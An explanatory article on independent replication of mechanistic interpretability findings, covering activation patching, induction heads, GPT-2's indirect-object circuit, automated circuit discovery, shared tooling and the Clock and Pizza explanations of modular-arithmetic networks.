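# Independent Replication of Mechanistic Interpretability Results Across Labs

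## What it takes to replicate a finding about the inside of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers examine a neural network's internal parts to try to explain how it produces its output. Engineers choose how a network trains, but nobody writes the procedure it ends up following, which is encoded in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Early work focused on image-recognition networks, and the field turned to language models in the early 2020s. Researchers now disagree about the field's standards, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu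 and colleagues, 2026) cites several recent papers in which researchers call for claims that others can falsify and reproduce.

A replication is an attempt by people other than the original authors to obtain a published result again. In mechanistic interpretability, the word covers several quite different activities, and understanding why requires some idea of what a result looks like.

### The parts of a transformer

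Most of the language models that interpretability researchers study are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treat this vector as the start of a running total, which they call the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream. Every layer of the network reads from it and adds its output back in, so that at the end

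final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

Two sorts of layer do the adding. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head moves information from one token position to another. Its output at position i is

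h_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, where j is i or an earlier position. A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the shares add up to one. The matrices W_V and W_O determine what the head reads and what it writes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately, passing its vector through a set of simple units called neurons. Elhage and colleagues made much less progress on MLP layers than on heads, and for most of their paper they studied toy models without MLP layers.

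Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, such as the residual stream at some layer and position, the output of an attention head, or the value of a neuron. Unlike the weights, they change from one prompt to the next.

### One prompt, several kinds of evidence

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model completes with "Rome". Where in the network does the answer come from?

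A researcher could start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. For example, they could collect the activations at the names of a few hundred landmarks, train a probe to predict the country, and test it on landmarks left out of the training. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the country, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations, and an activation can encode a property that no later layer uses.

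To learn what the network uses, one has to interfere with it. Ablation overwrites an activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and observes what breaks. Patching overwrites it with an activation from a different prompt. The standard recipe, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out step by step, goes like this for the Colosseum:

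1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
3. See how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show in *PatchLens* that a single patch can change a model's answer. When they copy the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" into the Colosseum run, the model answers "Paris".

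The results of activation patching depend on choices that are easy to overlook. If the original prompt is an English sentence about a landmark, patching from a sentence about another landmark locates the parts of the network that deal with landmarks, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that register the language. Heimersheim and Nanda also show that the direction of the patch matters. Suppose part C does its work only when parts A and B both supply it. Corrupting one part at a time in a working run breaks the behaviour at A, B and C, so the experiment finds three parts. Restoring one part at a time in a corrupted run recovers the behaviour only at C, because restoring A still leaves B corrupted. If either A or B is enough on its own, corrupting finds only C and restoring finds all three. Two careful teams can therefore publish different lists of parts for the same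 behaviour in the same network without either making a mistake, so a replicator has to know which prompts the original experiment used and in which direction it patched.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this place is in Italy". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Single neurons make poor features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An SAE has its own training settings and random seed, so a replicator has to get the SAE right as well as the experiment that uses it.

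A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour. In a circuit for locating the Colosseum, for example, MLP layers might add "Rome" to the residual stream at the landmark's name, a head might move that information to the last position, and the final layers might turn it into the answer. To test a proposed circuit, researchers leave its parts intact, disable or patch everything else, and check whether the model still answers "Rome". The degree to which it does is the circuit's faithfulness. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) orders the three kinds of evidence: probing can show whether a network encodes a property, patching whether a part causes a behaviour, and circuit analysis which algorithm connects input to output. Replicating one kind of result does not replicate the next.

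### Five things that go by the name of replication

The least demanding form of replication is to download the authors' code and run it. If this reproduces the published numbers, then the authors reported what their program produced, and the program runs on another machine. But rerunning the code also reproduces its bugs. If an indexing error made the authors patch layer 19 when they meant layer 20, everyone who reruns the code will patch layer 19 too.

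Reimplementation on the same weights is a harder test. The replicator writes new code from the description of the method and applies it to the network used in the original study. Success shows that the result does not depend on a quirk of the original code and that the description was good enough to work from. Failure is hard to interpret because the original result may be wrong, the description may lack a detail, or the replicator may have made a mistake, and the failed run alone will rarely show which. Even a complete success is evidence about only one set of weights.

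Training a network again from a new random seed and repeating the analysis tests whether a finding holds for the training recipe or only for one run of it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that this requires deciding what would count as finding the same thing. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 1 of layer 3 to do the same thing in both runs. Trott proposes five respects in which two mechanisms can correspond: what they do, where they sit, when they appear in training, how they connect to other parts, and what region of weight or activation space they occupy. He tested some of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the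 runs, near 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens of text, and one curve of attention against training time fitted all the runs closely (R² = 0.95). Their positions varied much more. A replication with a new seed would therefore support a claim that such heads form early in training, but might well contradict a claim about their position.

Looking for the effect in a different model tests how general it is. The new model may differ in size, design and training data all at once, so a negative result is only weak evidence against the original claim, which was about another network. Positive results also need care, because a matching measurement could be reported as a successful replication even if the proposed explanation was not confirmed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat, on open models, a published result about how a language model plans the rhyme at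 the end of a line of verse. The replicators obtained a curve of the same shape as the original figure but, as they state clearly, did not find the internal features that were supposed to explain it.

Finally, two groups sometimes reach the same result independently. This is not strictly replication, since neither group set out to repeat the other's work, but it can be very strong evidence for the result because the groups share no code and no expectation of what they should find. They may still share a method with a common flaw. Their agreement also doesn't show whether an outsider could replicate the result from either paper alone, because neither group had to work from the other's paper.

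### An exact copy of the object

Reimplementation on the same weights is possible only because an artificial network is a file that can be copied. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah gives this as a reason his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. When a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, colleagues elsewhere cannot examine it because their animals have different neurons, and the discoverer will soon lose access to it as well. In contrast, Olah and his collaborators all know that unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars, and anyone who downloads the network can check.

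When a network has open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, a second lab can study exactly the same network as the first. If their results disagree, the cause has to be the method, the data or the analyst. Few sciences can rule out differences in the object studied. In biology, for example, a replication might fail because the mice were different.

Companies keep the weights of many of their strongest models private, and Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that outsiders cannot do mechanistic work on such models. For open-weight models, they conclude that it is "sometimes" possible. The weights fix the network, but explaining why a mechanism formed may also require the training data or training code. Differences in hardware, software versions and the numerical precision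 of the stored weights can also change a model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of work on how networks pack many features into few dimensions, says that repeating a finding depends on the model, the learned dictionary of features, the data and the evaluation procedure. Someone who has the model but lacks the dictionary can study the original network, but not the original features.

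### How a result travels

So what does an outsider need, beyond the weights? A result can travel from one laboratory to another through five channels:

- Text: papers, appendices, research updates and forum posts, which together make up the written record.
- Weights and data: the trained network, any SAEs or probes trained on it, and the prompts or texts that the authors used.
- Code: the program that ran the experiment.
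- Tuning lore: practical knowledge of settings, tricks and signs of failure that makes a method work, and that papers often leave out.
- Contact with the authors: questions by email, conversations, visits, a shared colleague.

Replicating the Colosseum patch takes more than the model's weights and a paragraph describing the idea. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft and colleagues note. If the other landmark's name splits into three, the positions in the two prompts no longer line up. An experienced researcher checks for this by habit, but a newcomer may spend a week patching the wrong position. The code would show which position to patch, though perhaps only as an unexplained index, and an author could identify it in a one-line email.

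Published papers often leave out details needed to replicate them. According to *Planning or Improvisation?*, the original paper on rhymes gave no steering strengths (how strongly the experimenters changed a feature's activation) and no baseline probabilities, and its figures were interactive graphics without numbers. The replicators had to infer these settings from the results.

Written accounts can leave out what sociologists of science call tacit knowledge, which people use without having put it into words, and perhaps without being able to. The best-known study of it, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed seven British laboratories as they tried to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. Many articles about the laser soon appeared, but the early ones did little more than claim priority, and nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from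 written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Go-betweens who had all the details but had never built a laser were no help. Competitors deliberately withheld some of the missing information, but much of it was missing because the builders themselves did not know which details mattered. For example, one laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes to the tolerances it thought necessary, while another successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

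Tacit knowledge should be less of an obstacle to replication in interpretability than it was in laser-building, because code records every setting, including those its author thought unimportant, and lasers came with no such record. But code doesn't record failed runs or the reasons for a choice. Laser builders also had a clearer test of success, since a laser either works or doesn't. Replicators have no comparable test for whether a circuit is the right one, and Collins and Evans observe in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that judging whether a replication has succeeded can itself draw on tacit knowledge.

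### How often is the text enough?

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) provides an older base rate for machine learning as a whole. Raff looked back on his own attempts, made between 2012 and 2017, to implement 255 papers dating from 1984 to 2017, each of which proposed at least one new algorithm. He wrote all the code himself. He excluded papers if he had looked at the original code before succeeding, as well as papers by people he knew well. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims. For claims about speed, the right order of magnitude was enough.

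He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5 percent. He did not use any released code, and his success rate did not differ significantly between papers that had released it and papers that had not. He succeeded 72 percent of the time when a paper included its hyperparameters (the settings an experimenter picks before training) or how they were chosen, compared with 38 percent when it included neither. He reproduced all 45 of the papers that he could implement after a single reading, but only 14 of the 75 that took him six readings or more.

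Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and received replies about 26. He replicated 22 of those 26 papers, but only one of the 24 for which he received no reply.

Getting a reply may not account for the whole difference between a 4 percent and an 85 percent success rate. Raff often wrote because something in a paper was unclear or missing, so these papers were probably harder to replicate than average; his success rate across the other 205 was 68 percent. Authors who reply may also write better papers or have sounder results, and Raff himself suggests that a reply may have made him try harder. Still, the difference is very large, and it fits his recollection of why attempts failed. An author can clear up ambiguous notation, a missing step, a gradient nobody had written out or an unreported setting in a few sentences.

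These rates do not carry over very far to interpretability. All the attempts came from one person, with one set of skills and interests. AI agents may eventually widen the pool of implementers, and *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a trial in which agents had to find ten known circuits again. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 deep learning papers, but he warns against extrapolating from his results by topic. He also failed with all ten papers that needed a computing cluster, and experiments on large language models can need one too. The more tables a paper had, the more often Raff reproduced it, and he suspects that this is because a table gives the implementer an exact number to aim at. Someone trying to find a circuit again may have only a diagram to work from.

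## 2021 to 2023: The first language-model circuits and the tools to find them again

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If token A came just before token B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability the model assigns to B as the next token. Chris Olah discovered induction heads at Anthropic, and Elhage and colleagues described them in December 2021. Researchers outside Anthropic soon found them in other models.

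### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key from the residual stream at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head gives that key's position.

In the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", treat "Durs" as A and "ley" as B. Two heads in different layers then produce the answer:

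1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head attends to the token just before and writes a record of it into the residual stream. The vector at "ley" now contains the information that "Durs" came before it.
2. At the second "Durs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches any position with "Durs" just before it. The key at "ley" fits, because of what the previous-token head wrote there.
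3. The induction head attends to "ley" and copies it to the present position, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

A single head could not do this, because its attention to a position depends only on the current token and the token at that position, and "ley" contains no information about what came before it. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two attention layers to form an induction head. When there is no match, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes very little.

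Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in a two-layer toy model. When they gave it a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, the heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Knowledge of English could not have helped, since random tokens have no usual successors. They also examined the weights for the matching and copying steps. Each step should map a token onto itself, and a matrix that does so tends to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the positive extreme for both steps. The team took this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy.

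### A larger claim, on models that outsiders did not have

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens better. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed and the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show this rise.

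Two things forming together need not be cause and effect, so the team also intervened. In one experiment they let each head blend a position's key with the key one position back:

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. This change makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With it, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had not done without it, and deeper models developed it earlier. The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads and found that nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

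Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their case was weaker for large models. The compute needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than model size, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as medium and correlational. All 34 models, except some trained on a different dataset, had also seen the same tokens in the same order.

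Outsiders could not check these results on the same networks because Anthropic had not released the weights of its models, the largest of which had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The 2021 paper had also been vague about what exactly counts as an induction head, and its eigenvalue test becomes much harder to apply in large models with MLP layers. In 2022 the team defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's score. This definition helped replicators a great deal, because anyone who can read a model's attention patterns can run the test on any model from a description a few lines long.

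Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, used the published criterion to look for induction heads in the open weights of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, with computing time from EleutherAI, a group that trains open models. He found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. In GPT-2 XL, head 20 of layer 21 met the criterion. When he gave the model a paragraph of Harry Potter twice, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

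Adam Scherlis reported a more thorough test from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. His group reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers. They then replaced a head's real attention pattern with the idealised pattern from the theory, and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating the head. For the previous-token head, the idealised pattern recovered 99 percent of the performance lost through ablation. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

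Anthropic invited both comments from people it knew were working on induction heads, and published them at the end of the paper. Lieberum had also corresponded with the team while it was writing the paper. Someone who had looked for induction heads and failed to find them would have been less likely to appear among the commenters. Still, Olah wrote in February 2023 that a number of researchers had reproduced the general results.

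Researchers outside Anthropic later ran some of the ablations that Anthropic's work had lacked. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating every induction head in open models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a task with artificial token sequences, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. This is good causal evidence that induction heads matter for this task, but it doesn't show how much of in-context learning on ordinary text they explain.

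Lieberum noticed that a model easily learns induction from synthetic texts only four tokens long, and suspected that the statistics of the data matter more than the length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues later studied theoretically when induction heads form (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025). They found that length also matters, at least in a simplified transformer, where the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

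### The indirect-object circuit

An induction head and its partner form a small circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research tried to map a much larger one in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model that anyone could download, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

Their task was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The team generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before it converts scores to probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

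Even this simple figure can mislead a replicator, who might expect 99 percent, get 80, and waste days looking for a bug. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a test bed, reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for GPT-2 small. The gap presumably comes mostly from scoring. Preferring Mary to John is easier than ranking Mary above every other word in the vocabulary, and the model's average probability for the right name was only 49 percent in the team's tests.

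Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. In the example, it works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it first stood. Previous-token heads and induction heads supply the same signal by another route.
2. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and turn the next heads' attention away from John.
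3. Three name-mover heads attend to the name that remains, Mary, and copy it to the output.

The other two classes were a surprise. Two negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, which may limit the model's loss when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers take over only when the regular ones are knocked out. When the team knocked out all three regular name movers, the circuit's logit difference fell by just 5 percent, so a researcher who relied on simple ablation could easily have concluded that they hardly mattered.

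To trace the connections, the team devised path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output everywhere, so the effect may pass through any number of later heads. To isolate one route, the experimenter runs the model on a prompt and swaps in the head's output from a corrupted version with three unrelated names, but only along the route to a chosen destination. That route may pass through MLP layers but not through other attention heads. Everything after the destination runs as normal. If the logit difference drops sharply, the connection matters.

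The team worked backwards from the output. They first patched the paths from each head to the final scores, which identified the name movers. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found the S-inhibition heads. A third round of patching led them to the heads that detect the repeated name.

To measure faithfulness, they kept the circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over the three-name prompts. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the whole model and C for the circuit:

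F(M) = 3.56, and |F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The gap is 13 percent of the model's score, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance. Later work usually quotes this number, but the same paper gives good reasons not to rely on it alone. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer heads in some other classes, had a gap of only 0.1, so the worse explanation did at least as well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score. They also left the MLP layers intact throughout, although knocking out every MLP layer except the first destroyed the behaviour. From 2024 onwards, other researchers took up these doubts about faithfulness scores and tested circuits on new training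 seeds.

### Automating the search

Conmy, one of the five researchers behind the indirect-object circuit, went on to automate part of the work with four new colleagues. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. The algorithm starts with every edge in place, works from the output back to the input, and tries removing one edge at a time by patching in its value from a corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge for good if

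D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

G is the full model and H is what remains of it so far. D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far H's predictions differ from G's, and τ is a threshold the user picks. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Before the search starts, a person has to choose the behaviour, write the prompts and their corrupted counterparts, and decide what counts as a node. The algorithm replaces the long series of patching experiments that would follow, but a person still has to work out what each surviving part does.

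Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had found by hand. One of these circuits lets GPT-2 small complete prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges. The earlier study had found all 68, and they covered all five types of component in the circuit. In a small model trained on ordinary text, ACDC picked out two induction heads and the previous-token head that feeds them, which also matched earlier work.

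On the indirect-object task, one run returned only heads that belong to the published circuit, and enough of them to perform the task. But the search missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. This is expected, because a method that keeps whatever helps performance will discard parts that hurt it, even if the model uses them.

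The search's accuracy also depended heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored it by the area under a curve that plots correct edges against false ones as the threshold varies, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object circuit. With the same weights and target circuit, the score fell to 0.59 when they replaced KL divergence with the task's own measure, and to 0.54 when they kept KL divergence but replaced activations with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. Yet for two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, zeros gave perfect recovery while corrupted prompts did poorly. A newcomer therefore could not safely copy settings from one task to the next.

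Conmy and colleagues could see which settings worked because they already had a circuit to compare against, which someone studying a new behaviour would not have. They acknowledge that the existing circuit may also be wrong. The hand-made indirect-object circuit has 1,041 edges, and its discoverers probably included some that do not matter and missed some that do. High agreement shows that the algorithm reproduces what careful people concluded using similar methods, but it is weaker evidence that those conclusions were right.

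### The same parts in a larger model

Testing a model with different weights shows more directly whether the circuit was peculiar to one network. Wang and colleagues had taken a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the output. But not all of these heads attended to the two names, and the team suspected that something more complicated was happening.

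In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo and colleagues used the published account of the indirect-object circuit and the open weights of GPT-2 medium to reproduce the circuit in that model. They then studied a second task, naming the colour of an object, and found that about 78 percent of the heads in its circuit also belonged to the indirect-object circuit. So much overlap would be surprising if the original classes of heads applied only to one set of prompts.

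In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tried small variations on the original prompts and found that the model reused the circuit with extra input connections, according to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026). A circuit diagram based on one set of templates is therefore best read as describing what the model does on those templates.

Students have probably rebuilt this circuit more often than researchers have. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety, includes an exercise that takes them through the main experiments in code. Success confirms that the published patterns are there in GPT-2 small and that a beginner can learn to find them. But students start with the weights, a working library, the list of heads and, if needed, the solutions, so the exercise doesn't test whether the paper alone would have been enough. By 2026, an AI replicator might also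 know the result beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, outlined its main classes of heads, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

### How the tools travelled

Almost all these experiments require software that can pause a model in the middle of a computation, read an activation, and perhaps change it. A researcher can write this software for a small model in an afternoon, but writing it for a model spread over many processors is a serious engineering task.

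Anthropic built a tool called Garcon, which it came to use for essentially all its interpretability work. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Garcon*, published alongside the first induction-head paper. The tool names points inside a model where a researcher can attach a short function, for example to save the activation there, set it to zero or replace it. The researcher writes the same few lines of code whether the model is tiny or huge. Garcon was only about 1,000 lines long, but it depended on so much of Anthropic's other software that the team published the idea instead of the program and invited other laboratories to get in touch. The team did release PySvelte, a library for interactive diagrams, and a set of practice problems. They also posted videos about the toy models, which the forum summary *transformer circuits* describes as more detailed than the paper.

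Outsiders therefore lacked a working equivalent of Garcon for models they could download. Neel Nanda, who had co-written both induction-head papers and the description of Garcon, released one after leaving Anthropic. His open-source library, released first as EasyTransformer and then, in 2022, as TransformerLens, loads open models such as GPT-2 and, like Garcon, lets the user attach functions to named activations. Wang and colleagues published their code in a Redwood repository called Easy-Transformer.

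Google DeepMind built its own tools, partly because its researchers work in JAX, a framework that compiles a model before running it, whereas TransformerLens uses PyTorch. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, János Kramár explains that interpretability researchers also need access points throughout a codebase that other people own and keep changing, and that a private copy soon goes out of date. He instead kept a list of small edits that the software applies to the model's code when it loads. He also found attached functions of the kind used in Garcon and TransformerLens clumsier than necessary, so he made the model pause at each activation, which let a researcher step through them in an ordinary loop. At first the team was only looking into whether it could publish parts of this software. On 31 July 2024 it announced that it had released the software as a library called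 Mishax.

The three tools differ considerably internally, but some of the same people were involved. Nanda and Conmy appear in that update as DeepMind researchers.

### How independent were the replicators?

Nanda contributed to much of this work. He analysed the toy models with Olah for the 2021 paper and helped write the code that scored heads for the 2022 one. Wang and colleagues thank him for feedback, as do Conmy and colleagues. He also wrote a guide for newcomers, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, because the field's terms were scattered across many papers. Redwood contributed almost as much. Its researchers replicated induction heads, discovered the indirect-object circuit and supported the automated search. Alexandre Variengien worked on the indirect-object circuit and on the greater-than circuit, which ACDC later recovered.

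Does this matter? It depends on what could have gone wrong.

One worry is that a replication will inherit a bug from shared code. For example, a library bug caused an error in the first induction-head paper. Anthropic's researchers had written an internal library to speed up calculations with large matrices, and it used a shortcut that was mathematically invalid for one quantity. As a result, a diagram of how strongly heads in the two layers were connected left out some connections, and a replicator using the same library would have drawn the same faulty diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

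TransformerLens could spread an error in the same way, and much more widely. But its code is public, and its many users can compare its output with that of the original model. A widely used open library is probably safer from ordinary bugs than ten private ones. It also spares replicators failures that have nothing to do with the result they are testing.

Shared habits are harder to detect. If everyone learns to study attention heads, corrupt the names in the prompt, and score circuits by logit difference, everyone may overlook the same things. The indirect-object circuit is more exposed to this problem than induction heads are. Lieberum had been in touch with Anthropic, but Anthropic had not trained GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, so that contact could not have caused the induction heads in those models. His test was also simple enough that a head could clearly fail it. It takes many more judgements about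 method to decide whether a list of 26 heads is the right explanation of a behaviour, and Conmy and colleagues used the original team's list as the standard of success. Their work is best regarded as an extension of the original research, since one of them had helped discover the circuit. Merullo and colleagues provide more independent evidence because they studied a model in which the answer was not already known.

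Personal contact also makes it hard to tell how much readers could learn from the papers alone. Early circuit research spread much as laser-building did in Collins's study, through former colleagues, joint programmes and comments on drafts. For induction heads, the behavioural definition was probably enough by itself, since it fits in a few lines and needs little tuning. No one tested whether the text alone was enough to rebuild the indirect-object circuit, because Wang and colleagues released their code with the paper and everyone who rebuilt the circuit afterwards could consult it.

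## 2022 to 2025: Small arithmetic networks and rival explanations of the same results

Outside researchers who replicated the findings on induction heads and the indirect-object circuit mostly agreed with the original teams' interpretations. For small arithmetic networks, however, outside researchers reproduced many of the original measurements but explained them differently.

Arithmetic is a convenient test because researchers can check a network's answer to every possible question. Addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, has just 12,769 questions. Mathematicians also understand the task completely. If researchers struggle to agree on how a network does this task, they can expect more trouble explaining a language model.

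### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network quickly memorised these pairs but at first failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle.

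The method is easier to follow with modulus 7. Space the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that each step is about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4, the network would do the following:

1. It turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43).
2. It combines them using two trigonometric identities:

   cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

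   sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The result is (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2, which is the right answer because 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between the candidate and this position. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, and the others score less than zero.

With modulus 113, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and very little noise could change the result. Using several circles with different step sizes solves this problem. If the modulus-7 network had a second circle with steps twice as large, 1 and 3 would each score −0.22 on it. Each would then total 0.40 over both circles, while the right answer would total 2. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles.

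They found the circles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Each circle corresponds to one of five frequencies, and a formula containing only those five explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's output scores. When they removed any one of the five from the output, the loss rose considerably, and when they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 percent. They published a notebook with their code and the trained weights.

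The pattern has also appeared in a very different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applies the same Fourier analysis to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned to add numbers given as images. The same trigonometric identities fitted the model's internal values well.

### The Clock and the Pizza

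Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both kinds usually arranged the numbers in circles, so a replicator who checked only for circles would have reported success both times.

But the two networks used the circles differently. The one with ordinary attention added the angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. The other averaged the two points, a method they named the Pizza because it works inside the circle, where a pizza has its toppings.

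In the earlier example of 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint of the two positions is (−0.56, −0.70), which lies at 231.4 degrees, halfway between their angles. Doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. These are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative.

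The two methods also produce different scores. If w is the step on the circle, the score for candidate c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre. Using several circles makes up for these low scores. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. When they kept three, it was 91.4 percent.

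The formulas let researchers test which method a network used. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula might have accepted 75 percent as a decent fit and attributed the rest to noise.

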